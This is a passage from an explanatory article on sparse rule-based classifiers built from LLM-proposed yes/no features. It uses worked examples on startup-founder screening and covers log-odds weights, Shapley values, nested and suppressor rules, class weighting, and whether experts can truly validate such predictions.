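# Sparse rule-based classifiers built on features proposed by language models, and whether experts can validate their predictions

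## How a prediction is built from yes/no rules

A sparse rule-based classifier predicts a yes/no outcome, such as whether a startup will succeed or a patient will be readmitted to hospital, from a short list of yes/no statements about the case. Each statement, or rule, has a number. The classifier adds up the numbers of the rules that hold and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians have built similar models for most of a century, but using a large language model (LLM) to write the rules is newer. In some systems, an LLM also decides whether each rule holds in each case.

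These classifiers are attractive because a person can read the result. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that screens startup founders for investors, defines interpretability as whether predictions "decompose into human-readable factors that domain experts can validate". The decomposition is arithmetic that anyone can confirm from the formula below, but the formula doesn't show whether an expert, given the factors, can tell a right one from a wrong one.

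### From a case to a probability

First, an LLM receives a prompt describing the task, usually with some example cases and their outcomes, and writes candidate rules. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the name and description of a dataset, a definition of the outcome and 40 random rows. It returned a list of features and a prompt for extracting each one. In a second workflow, the researchers wrote the list themselves and used an LLM only for extraction. Other systems propose rules over several rounds. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) have the LLM suggest replacements for one rule at a time. They give it only part of the data, say half, and use the rest to decide whether to accept a replacement.

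The system then checks whether each rule holds for each case. If the case is a structured record, the rule can be a line of code. For example, a "prior exit" rule tests whether a founder has already sold a company or taken one public. It returns true if the founder's record lists at least one past acquisition or stock-market listing. The code always gives the same answer for the same record, but it can only use what the record's fields contain.

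If the case is free text, an evaluator LLM usually answers the yes/no questions. One of the rules in Feng and colleagues' paper is "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) puts the full list of features and the text into a single prompt and gets back a string of zeros and ones. An LLM can answer many more questions than code can, since a note may make it obvious that a patient is elderly without giving an age. But it also adds a new source of error, because LLMs hallucinate and sometimes annotate concepts incorrectly, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

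By either route the result is a table with one row per case, one column per rule, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. These values are the activations. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns one weight per rule from the cases whose outcomes are already known:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of rule $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the baseline, the total for a case where no rule holds. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1.

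The total is in log-odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.25 means odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −1.1 in this example. A log-odds of zero means a probability of 0.5, and negative values mean a lower probability.

Take a model with invented weights: baseline −2.6, prior exit +0.9, top-10 university +0.6. Four kinds of founder are possible.

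| Rules that hold | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.6 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Top-10 university only | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Prior exit only | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Both | −1.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For a founder with both, the log-odds are −2.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 = −1.1, which is a probability of 0.25. Without the exit, the log-odds fall to −2.0 and the probability to 0.12. Adding a weight to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the exponential of that weight, which is called the odds ratio. The odds ratio for a prior exit is exp(0.9), so an exit multiplies the odds by about 2.5 whatever else is true of the founder.

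The change in probability is not constant. The exit raises the probability by 13 percentage points for the founder with the famous degree and by about 8 for the one without. Someone who reads "2.5 times the odds" as "2.5 times the chance" will expect a probability of 0.12 to become 0.30, but the model gives 0.25. This error is small here and grows as probabilities rise.

An LLM can easily write a hundred rules, and plain logistic regression would give nearly all of them some weight. To keep fewer rules, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, chose the weights that minimise the prediction error on the training cases plus $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, a penalty called the lasso. A rule's weight stays at exactly zero, which removes the rule from the model, if moving it slightly away from zero would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. A larger $\lambda$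 generally removes more rules, and the usual way to set it is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-back cases. The elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the weights, which shrinks the weights but doesn't by itself set any to zero. Feng and colleagues instead fix the number of rules in advance, often at about five.

The lasso penalizes rare rules more heavily than common ones. A rule that holds for 3% of cases needs a much larger weight than one that holds for half of them to change the predictions as much overall, and the penalty grows with the weight. Friedman and Popescu kept this bias on purpose, because a rare rule's weight is estimated from few training cases and is therefore less reliable. As a result, a reader can't tell from a small weight alone whether a rare rule's pattern is weak or the data just held few examples of it.

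### What it means to decompose

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model has *simulatability* if a person can use the inputs and weights to work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if someone can say how its training procedure behaves, for instance by proving that it will converge to a single solution. Researchers still sort models this way, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

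A classifier with five rules is simulatable, meaning a person can work through it by hand. The founder example takes two additions and a table lookup. A classifier with two hundred rules would not be simulatable. Lipton concluded more generally that neither linear models nor rule-based systems are inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list.

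Only part of the pipeline is algorithmically transparent. Statisticians understand very well how to fit the weights once the table of zeros and ones exists, but nobody can currently explain in the same way why the LLM proposed these thirty rules and not thirty others.

The claim that predictions split into factors experts can validate depends on decomposability. Lipton added the condition that the inputs themselves be individually understandable, which rules out models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. LLM-proposed features meet part of this condition because they are written as sentences, but a reader must also be able to follow how each feature gets its value. A reader can trace how the founder's record led to a 1 if code computes the activation, but not if an evaluator LLM supplies it. In that case, the sum depends on an answer the reader has to verify some other way.

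Lipton also warned against trusting weights just because they look intuitive. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. So if an LLM doesn't propose a rule about age, the expert may see a vaccination weight whose sign looks wrong, even though the vaccination rule itself is clearly worded.

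The decomposition guarantees only that the baseline plus the contributions exactly equals the log-odds that the model used. A post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after an opaque model has made its prediction, comes with no such guarantee.

### Older models of the same shape

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces risk scores back to a 1928 model of parole violation. Doctors use a well-known modern one, CHADS2, to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table then converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. Each point adds roughly 0.4 to the log-odds, so CHADS2 behaves much like the founder model, except that the table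 replaces the exponential calculation. A panel of experts chose the factors and points for CHADS2. Other medical scores came from regression, and *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) quotes the method used for one of them, which was to multiply each coefficient by ten and round. Ustun and Rudin replaced these methods with an algorithm that searches for the best small whole-number points and certifies when it has found them.

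Computer scientists, meanwhile, developed methods that learn the rules from data. Friedman and Popescu's RuleFit takes its rules from decision trees. One of them covers unmarried renters aged 18 to 33 and raises their predicted odds of frequenting bars and night clubs. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) instead arranges rules in an ordered list, where the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Its list for Titanic passengers begins with adult men (21% survived), followed by the remaining third-class passengers (44%). A list has no weights to misread because nothing is added up, but readers must remember that each rule after the first applies only to cases no earlier rule covered. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), LLMs write rules that make up a complete classifier, with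 no separate model on top.

The most similar method is the concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict named concepts from an image and then to predict the label from those concepts alone. They used ten clinical concepts for knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 112 yes/no attributes for photographs of birds. Accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

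The design lets a person correct the values behind a prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value, and the prediction updates. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They gave two caveats that apply equally to LLM-written rules. Corrections make sense only if the model's version of a concept agrees with the real one, which someone has to measure. Also, changing a value in the model shows how the model responds, not what would happen if the fact itself changed.

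A detector labeled "wing color" may not respond to the color of the wing, and the mismatch can go unnoticed. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post hoc methods to examine what such models respond to in the input, and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful there. Feng and colleagues point out that graded answers make the problem worse. Asked whether a bird has a gray breast, a person who sees none answers 0, while a detector might return 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. That 0.2 carries extra information to the final step, and no human knows what it would mean to correct it. Strict yes/no answers at least remove this ambiguity.

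### Four things an expert could check

Suppose an investor reads the founder's prediction broken into its parts: a baseline of −2.6, +0.9 for a prior exit, and +0.6 for a top-10 university, which together give a probability of 0.25. "Validating" this prediction could mean any of four different tasks.

The expert could check whether the rule's wording is clear. For "top-10 university", she could ask whose ranking counts and whether a term as an exchange student qualifies. She could also ask whether the rule is relevant to founders at all. This is by far the easiest check because it requires only the rule and some knowledge of the field.

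An expert could check whether a rule's answer is true of a given founder, which requires the founder's record and sometimes facts beyond it. If code answers the rule, it returns a 1 whenever the list of acquisitions has an entry, so a wrong entry produces the same wrong answer on every run. If an LLM answers it, the expert has to reread the text. This is feasible for one case with two rules but tedious for a thousand cases with twenty. In research on concept bottleneck models, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) accounts for this effort by setting a budget on how many concepts a user may correct.

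The weight is harder for her to check, especially its size. She may well have a view on its direction, since few investors would expect a prior exit to count against a founder. But a weight of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 1.6, while 0.9 would multiply them by about 2.5. To tell the two apart from experience, she would need to have followed many founders who differed in their exits but were otherwise alike on the model's rules, and hardly anyone has done that. An analyst could estimate the weight from the dataset, but that would not be a check based on her expertise.

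Finally, the rules may leave out something decisive. For example, this founder may be in a lawsuit with her last co-founder, and no rule covers lawsuits. The investor can't see that gap in the decomposed prediction, so she has to think of it herself. Feng and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that when the pool of candidate concepts lacks important ones, the model may also mislead its users about which concepts matter. This happens in the flu example, where leaving out one concept produces a strange weight on another.

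Success at one of these jobs is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a rule can be clear and relevant but false for the case at hand. So when a system's developers write that experts can validate its predictions, readers need to know which of the four jobs they mean.

### Why a convincing rule may still be wrong

Mahesh and colleagues write that investors can validate the factors "against their own judgment". Taken literally, this means comparing the factors with what the investors already believe. A factor that matches those beliefs is plausible, but whether it is correct depends on the founder's history and on how similar founders have fared, and an investor's judgment is only a guide to those facts.

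In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish three ideas that often appear together. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from prior knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it. For example, among rules that predict the quality of life in a city, raters liked the rule that a host of the summer Olympics ranks high and disliked one that counted the musical bands and airlines founded there, although both kinds of rule discriminated well between cities.

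They then ran a series of experiments that collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 paid online workers. Each participant saw two machine-learned rules, typically a shorter and a longer one, and marked which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths by country, quality of life in cities and film ratings. The researchers chose these topics so that people could understand a rule without being able to judge reliably whether it was valid, and they told participants they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. Participants had no strong preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they leaned slightly toward longer ones. Something other than validity was influencing their choices, and the researchers point to known biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed description as more likely than a vaguer one that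 includes it.

These were laypeople, and experts know more. But an investor looking at a weight of +0.9 is in a rather similar position, since she fully understands the statement yet has little way to judge the number.

A separate literature contrasts plausibility with *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Weighted rules mostly avoid this problem, because their contributions are the calculation that produces the prediction. But an explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about LLMs that explain their own predictions, and cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect. Those explanations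 were free text, so the finding is only a reason for caution about short lists of weighted rules.

The founder example could go wrong this way if the "exit" on her record was a distress sale that returned no money to anyone. The factor would still be plausible, and the +0.9 would still accurately describe what the model did, but an investor who simply accepted the factor would have checked neither the sale nor the weight.

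### Evidence that bears on the claim

Mathematical analysis can establish what a weight means, and when that meaning no longer holds, without any data on people. Benchmark tests measure how well the finished model predicts on new cases, but a model can score well even if several of its rules are bad. Resampling reruns the pipeline on a different sample of cases to check whether it produces the same rules. If a rule disappears, an expert's approval of it meant less than it seemed to. Audits compare the yes/no answers with records or human labels to test directly whether activations are true.

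Expert reviews are harder to interpret. When specialists approve proposed features or learned weights, their approval is evidence that these are plausible, but it is evidence that they are correct only if someone already knows which ones are wrong. Controlled experiments can meet that condition by planting errors and counting how many people catch them, so they come closest to testing whether experts can validate predictions. Case reports of readable models in actual use can show that an expert once caught a serious fault, but not how many others went unnoticed.

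## Mathematical analysis of what the weights show and hide

### What is exact

In the founder model of the previous section (baseline −2.6, prior exit +0.9, top-10 university +0.6), the baseline and the weights of the features a founder has sum exactly to the log-odds. If a correction removes the prior exit from a founder's record, her log-odds fall by exactly 0.9, whatever her other features are. Both facts follow from the formula alone, so they hold even if the model predicts poorly.

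They hold only while the weights stay fixed. Changing one activation from 1 to 0 does not affect the other weights, but a developer who deletes the whole rule will normally refit the model, which changes the remaining weights too, sometimes substantially.

Many post hoc explanations report a related quantity, the Shapley value, usually computed with a method called SHAP. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. For a prediction, start from the average prediction and reveal the answers for one case in some order, noting how much the expected prediction changes when each rule's turn comes. A rule's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two rules,

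$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected log-odds of someone about whom we know only the answers in $S$. If the model is linear and the rules are statistically independent, both brackets equal $w_1(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)$, because learning the answer to rule 2 changes nothing about rule 1. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the general version:

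$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

For a yes/no rule, the mean $\bar{x}_j$ is the rule's coverage. If 3% of founders have a prior exit and the rule's weight is 0.9, its Shapley value is 0.9 × 0.97 = +0.87 for a founder with an exit and −0.03 for a founder without one. The contribution of +0.9 is relative to a founder without an exit, while the Shapley value is relative to the average founder. The two are nearly equal for rare rules. But for a rule that holds in half of all cases, a weight of 0.9 gives a Shapley value of +0.45 when the rule holds and −0.45 when it doesn't, so a reader needs to know which of the two numbers is displayed.

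### Why the pieces don't add up as probabilities

In the founder model, an exit alone raises the probability by 8.5 percentage points and the degree alone raises it by 5.0. Someone who adds these up expects 13.5 points from having both, but the model's probability rises by 18.1. The other 4.5 points belong to neither rule. They arise because the sigmoid curve is steeper around −1.1, the log-odds with both rules, than around −2.6, so each rule moves the probability further when the other already holds. A display that reads "prior exit: +11 points" has divided up that remainder by some convention. (Shapley averaging, starting from a founder with neither, gives 10.8 points to the exit and 7.3 to the degree.)

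Now suppose the investor meets only founders whom the model rates above 0.20. Neither rule alone raises a founder's rating above 0.20, but the two together do. Each rule therefore deserves half the credit for the decision, even though one weight is 0.9 and the other is 0.6.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares Shapley values for three outputs of a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. The outputs are the log-odds, the probability and the accept/reject decision. Their Shapley values can differ in the reference point, in which input mattered most, and even in whether an input counted for or against. An input exactly at its average can have a Shapley value of zero for the log-odds and a positive one for the other two outputs. For the decision, the values also jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical loan applicants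 on either side of it may get quite different explanations. The exact decomposition therefore exists only in log-odds, and few investors or doctors think in log-odds.

### What an opaque model lets an expert check

It's worth asking which of the four checks from the previous section the alternatives to a sparse model would allow.

Boosted trees, a strong standard method for tabular data, add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. If the inputs have names, an expert can compare them with the record about as easily as she can check a rule. The weights are the problem, because the number SHAP returns for each input summarizes a function that she can't see.

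Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) made this complaint precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Many functions could be the model. Learning the model's prediction for one case rules out the functions that predict something else, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation *informative* if the functions that remain form a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random noise. SHAP explanations of decision trees are informative when the trees are shallow, but not when they can be of any depth. For linear models, SHAP recovers the coefficients. The result assumes that the reader knows nothing else about the model, so a reader can deduce more if the developer discloses that the trees are shallow or that an explanation also holds for all similar cases.

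When an LLM instead predicts directly and gives its reasons in sentences, an expert can judge whether those reasons are relevant and compare them with the record. But *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the LLM writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate access to how that process worked, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer.

Other evidence shows that an LLM's stated reasons do carry information about its criteria. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted an LLM's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations helped for every LLM tested, but even for the best ones they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the features that LLMs named as important with their SHAP values on bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence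 data. If Günther and colleagues are right, SHAP is an unreliable standard for a function as complex as an LLM. The three small open models also predicted poorly, with average ROC AUC scores between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, so even a perfectly faithful account of their reasons would have described poor reasoning.

| Check | Boosted trees or neural network, explained afterwards | LLM that predicts and gives reasons | Sparse rule model |
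|---|---|---|---|
| Is the factor clear and relevant? | Yes, if the inputs have names | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true of this case? | Yes, against the record | Yes, against the record | Yes, against the record |
| Is its weight right? | She sees a summary of a hidden function | She sees no fixed weight | She sees the exact weight but needs data to judge it |
| Is something missing? | She can search the inputs, if the developer lists them | She can't tell what else influenced the answer | She can search the full list of rules |

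The claim that "experts can validate it" therefore overstates the sparse model's advantage. An LLM's written reasons work about as well for the two easier checks. The sparse model is better for checking how much weight each factor received and whether any factor is missing, because it lists every factor and shows the actual weights used in the calculation.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

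Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation used alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a reader can't tell where.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The linear model included race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The race coefficient in ProPublica's model may therefore have no counterpart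 in COMPAS.

Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain a mistake.

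Her claim about accuracy applies only if the features are already meaningful, and she expected domain experts to build them. LLM-proposed features are meant to meet this condition with less effort, including for free text, but her argument gives no reason to think they do.

Some critics accept that post hoc explanations are unfaithful but deny that it matters much. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the image regions behind its output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science, where an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers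 then test. Both defences seem right about their own settings, but an investor deciding about one founder can't run a follow-up experiment and would like to know how the model reached its prediction.

A second reply is that readable models need scrutiny too. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Koike (2026) gives an example in *BAM*. Generalized additive models with pairwise interactions count as glass-box models because a developer can plot each pair's effect as a contour map, but in practice the contours are so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike restricted each map to a single smooth hill and came close to the original accuracy on six benchmarks.

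Readable models also take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets and found that those optimizing for sparsity took significantly longer to train. Rudin had already conceded this but argued that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

### A weight depends on the other rules

Yes/no rules overlap, although they have no contours to misread. In the founder-screening system of Mahesh and colleagues, the LLM first proposed a rule for founders with a prior exit. In the next round, when prompted for rules to fill gaps, it added "two or more prior exits" and "board experience combined with a prior exit". Any founder who satisfies either new rule also satisfies the original.

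Here is an invented set of 1,000 founders:

| Prior exits | Founders | Successes | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 72 | 8% | −2.44 |
| One | 50 | 13 | 26% | −1.05 |
| Two or more | 50 | 12 | 24% | −1.15 |

A logistic regression with the rules "any exit" and "two or more exits" has a baseline and two weights to fit three groups, so without a penalty it reproduces the success rates exactly. The baseline is −2.44. "Any exit" gets +1.40, the step from the first row to the second, and "two or more exits" gets −0.11, the step from the second row to the third. (The table's rounded figures are off by 0.01.)

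An expert who reads "two or more exits: −0.11" by itself will think that a second exit lowers a founder's score in the model, although founders with two exits succeed three times as often as those with none. She might reject a sound model, or she might accept the number and invent a reason for it, such as that founders who are already rich stop trying. But the weight only compares founders who have several exits with founders who have one. If the developer deletes "any exit" and refits the model, the weight changes from −0.11 to +1.17, because the comparison group is now everyone else.

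Shapley values don't give a single answer either. The simple formula assumes independent rules, and nested rules can't be independent. It gives "two or more exits" a value of −0.10 for a founder with two exits. If we compute $v(S)$ from the founders who share the known answers, as Aas and colleagues recommend, the value is +0.55, because learning that someone has two exits also reveals that she has one. A reader could therefore see −0.11, −0.10 or +0.55 for the same rule, founder and model, all correctly calculated.

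The lifts and coverages published by Mahesh and colleagues imply that about 142 of 4,500 real founders had an exit and about 39 of these succeeded. Of the 28 with at least two exits, 11 succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 25% for founders with exactly one exit and 39% for those with more. A model with only two rules, "at least one exit" and "at least two exits", would give the second a weight of about +0.69, so the sign would look sensible. But the log-odds of success are 1.95 higher for founders with several exits than for founders with none, and the weight is only about a third of that difference. Mahesh and colleagues write that the coefficients "provide interpretable importance weights", but they report none. The second rule also covers only 0.62% of founders, which is below their minimum of 1%, so it may never have entered the regression.

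### Suppressors, omitted rules and causes

A rule can earn a large weight without having any relation to success on its own. Suppose that banks hand out senior titles more freely than other employers do:

| | No senior title | Senior title | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never worked at a bank | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Worked at a bank | 4 of 175 (2.3%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 54 of 675 (8%) |

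Former bankers succeed exactly as often as everyone else, so a model with only the bank rule would give it a weight of zero. With both rules, the senior-title rule gets a weight of +1.56 and the bank rule gets −0.81. Statisticians call the bank rule a *suppressor* because it corrects the title rule, which overrates people with bank titles. An expert who compares −0.81 with her experience of former bankers will find that it doesn't fit, though she may understand why the weight is negative if she knows about bank titles.

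Some systems exclude suppressors. Mahesh and colleagues keep only rules whose lift is above 1.0, which would drop the bank rule because its lift is exactly 1.0. Without it, the weight of the senior title falls to +1.14, and the model predicts 12.9% for everyone with such a title, although the true rates are 20% and 10%. The bank rule is then an *omitted variable*, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. An omitted variable also explains the odd vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example.

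In logistic regression, leaving out a rule can change the other weights even if that rule is unrelated to the other rules. Suppose half of all founders have an unrecorded talent, and it is equally common among those with and without an exit. An exit raises the success rate from 50% to 80% among the talented and from 20% to 50% among the rest. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups, which gives a weight of 1.39. If the model leaves out talent, the success rates are 35% without an exit and 65% with one, and the weight falls to 1.24. So two models can assign different weights to the same rule even if neither has a biased sample or a calculation error.

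Reading every weight as a causal effect is a mistake that epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers typically list all the coefficients of a regression. If a top university helps founders mainly by getting them senior jobs, and the model has a rule for each, the university's weight leaves out the help that came through the job, because the regression compares founders who are alike on the job rule. One regression can't estimate both the university's whole effect and the job's effect, because the first requires leaving out the job rule and the second requires both rules, since the university influences both the job and success. An expert's causal knowledge therefore isn't a direct test of the weights, even when it is correct.

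### Balanced class weights and the baseline

When successes are rare, developers often train with balanced class weights, as Mahesh and colleagues did. The fitting procedure counts each success more heavily, so that successes and failures have equal total influence. The 1,000 invented founders with exits include 97 successes and 903 failures, so each success counts as much as 9.3 failures. This multiplies the odds in every group by 9.3, which adds ln(9.3) = 2.23 to the log-odds.

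In the exit example, only the baseline changes, rising from −2.44 to −0.21, while the weights stay at +1.40 and −0.11. The model now outputs 45% for founders with no exit, 77% for those with one and 75% for those with several, but the true rates are 8%, 26% and 24%. If the fit includes a penalty, or there are too few rules to match every group, the weights will usually also change somewhat.

The ranking of founders doesn't change here, and neither does the shortlist, provided the developer tunes the threshold on the same scale. Benchmarks that score shortlists therefore can't detect the problem. But an investor who reads "75%" as a probability will greatly overestimate the founder's chance of success. In a dataset like that of Mahesh and colleagues, where 9% of founders succeed, an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 9%.

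The simplest repair is to subtract the shift from the baseline. A better one is to fit a new baseline on held-back cases where successes occur at their natural rate, then check that about a quarter of the cases rated 25% succeed. This requires more successes than many projects have. *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM-written questions about founders, has an evaluation set of 8,204 founders with 158 successes, so a tenth of the set would contain about 16.

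### Many models with nearly the same fit

The weight of −0.11 in the exit example is estimated from 100 founders, 25 of whom succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.8. A weight of +0.5 would fit these founders nearly as well, so an expert who approves or rejects the minus sign is judging something the data don't determine.

Rudin calls the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best the *Rashomon set*. This set is often large when data are finite, and overlapping rules enlarge it because one can replace another. In the scorecards of Griffin and colleagues, 21 to 24 questions typically remained after near-duplicates were filtered out, and the median scorecard used 8. Eight questions can be chosen from that many in 200,000 to 735,000 ways, and 158 successes are too few to distinguish between them all. Discarding the weights also made no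 measurable difference, since an equal-weight vote scored an F0.5 of 0.097 and an elastic net 0.098, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.032 to +0.035. The rules that a penalty keeps can also change with the training sample.

Rudin found this encouraging because she suspected that a large set of accurate models probably contains a readable one, which would explain why readable models so often do well. But if models with very different weights predict equally well, good accuracy is weak evidence for any one set of weights, which makes the individual weights harder to validate.

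### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can easily repair the nested exit rules by rewriting them as "exactly one exit" and "two or more exits", with weights of +1.40 and +1.29. Predictions stay the same as long as the fit has no penalty, and both weights now compare founders with those who have no exit. This works less well for rules that only partly overlap, since three such rules can produce eight different combinations. The developer could also merge the two rules into "any exit", with a weight of +1.34 and a success rate of 25%. Merging loses almost nothing here, but in the data of Mahesh and colleagues it would hide the gap between 25% and 39%, which may be real even though the higher figure comes from only 28 founders.

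Automatic merging can remove distinct questions and miss redundant ones. Griffin and colleagues compare every pair of questions and, if the answers differ for fewer than 15% of founders, keep only the one with the higher precision. When they raised that cut-off to 20%, the filter removed too many questions and the F0.5 fell from 0.097 to 0.059. Rare questions are a particular problem. Two questions that each get a yes for 4% of founders can differ for at most 8%, so the filter treats them as duplicates even if no founder satisfies both. The researchers had to lower the cut-off to 1% when they added rare questions written by an investor. The filter can also miss nested rules. If a rule that covers 20% of founders sits entirely inside one that covers 50%, their answers differ for 30% of founders, so the filter keeps both. Checking whether one rule ever holds without the other would catch this.

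The developer can also use sign constraints, which forbid negative weights for rules that should count in a founder's favour. The fit then sets the weight of "two or more exits" to zero. Rudin lists similar constraints among the ways to build domain knowledge into a model. Sign constraints can also prevent a useful correction. If the bank rule's weight may not go below zero, the model again predicts 12.9% for every senior title. An expert also cannot validate the model by checking that all the signs agree with her beliefs, because the developer fixed those signs in advance.

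The equal-weight vote also fixes the size of every weight, so there are no coefficients to misread. But as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge, the vote can't discount a weak question. When rules are nested, it also counts the same evidence twice. A founder with two exits would get two points and a founder with one exit would get one, even though founders with one exit succeed slightly more often in the example.

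A developer can show experts several models that perform almost equally well, or the range of each weight across them, instead of changing the model. Experts can then see which weights have signs stable enough to be worth debating. Rudin also saw a benefit in letting domain experts choose the model they find most interpretable. But reading five models takes about five times as long as reading one, and an expert who picks the model that best matches her views hasn't tested those views.

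The easiest remedy is to print the raw success rate and the number of cases beside each weight. For the exit rules, the line would read "two or more exits: weight −0.11, 12 of 50 succeeded, against 8% of founders with no exit", and few readers would misjudge that. Mahesh and colleagues already publish lift and coverage for their top rules, so they would only need to add the weights. For a suppressor, though, the weight and the success rate will seem to conflict. The bank rule would have a weight of −0.81 beside a success rate identical to everyone else's, and the expert would need the full two-by-two table to see that both are correct.

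## Benchmark tests of rules written as program code

Benchmark scores show whether making rules readable reduces accuracy, and the published details show what an expert would see. The founder-screening study by Mahesh and colleagues offers the most to examine because its rules are short pieces of Python that an investor could in principle read.

### How the founder-screening system works

The data come from *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, half of them public. Each profile lists the founder's degrees, the university's QS world ranking, past jobs, and any earlier company of the founder's that went public or was acquired. A founder counts as successful if her latest company was sold or listed on the stock market at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million in funding. She counts as unsuccessful if it raised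 between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no exit or substantial new funding for eight years. A founder whose startup sold for $50 million fits neither definition. In the benchmark, 9% of founders are successful, compared with about 1.9% in the market.

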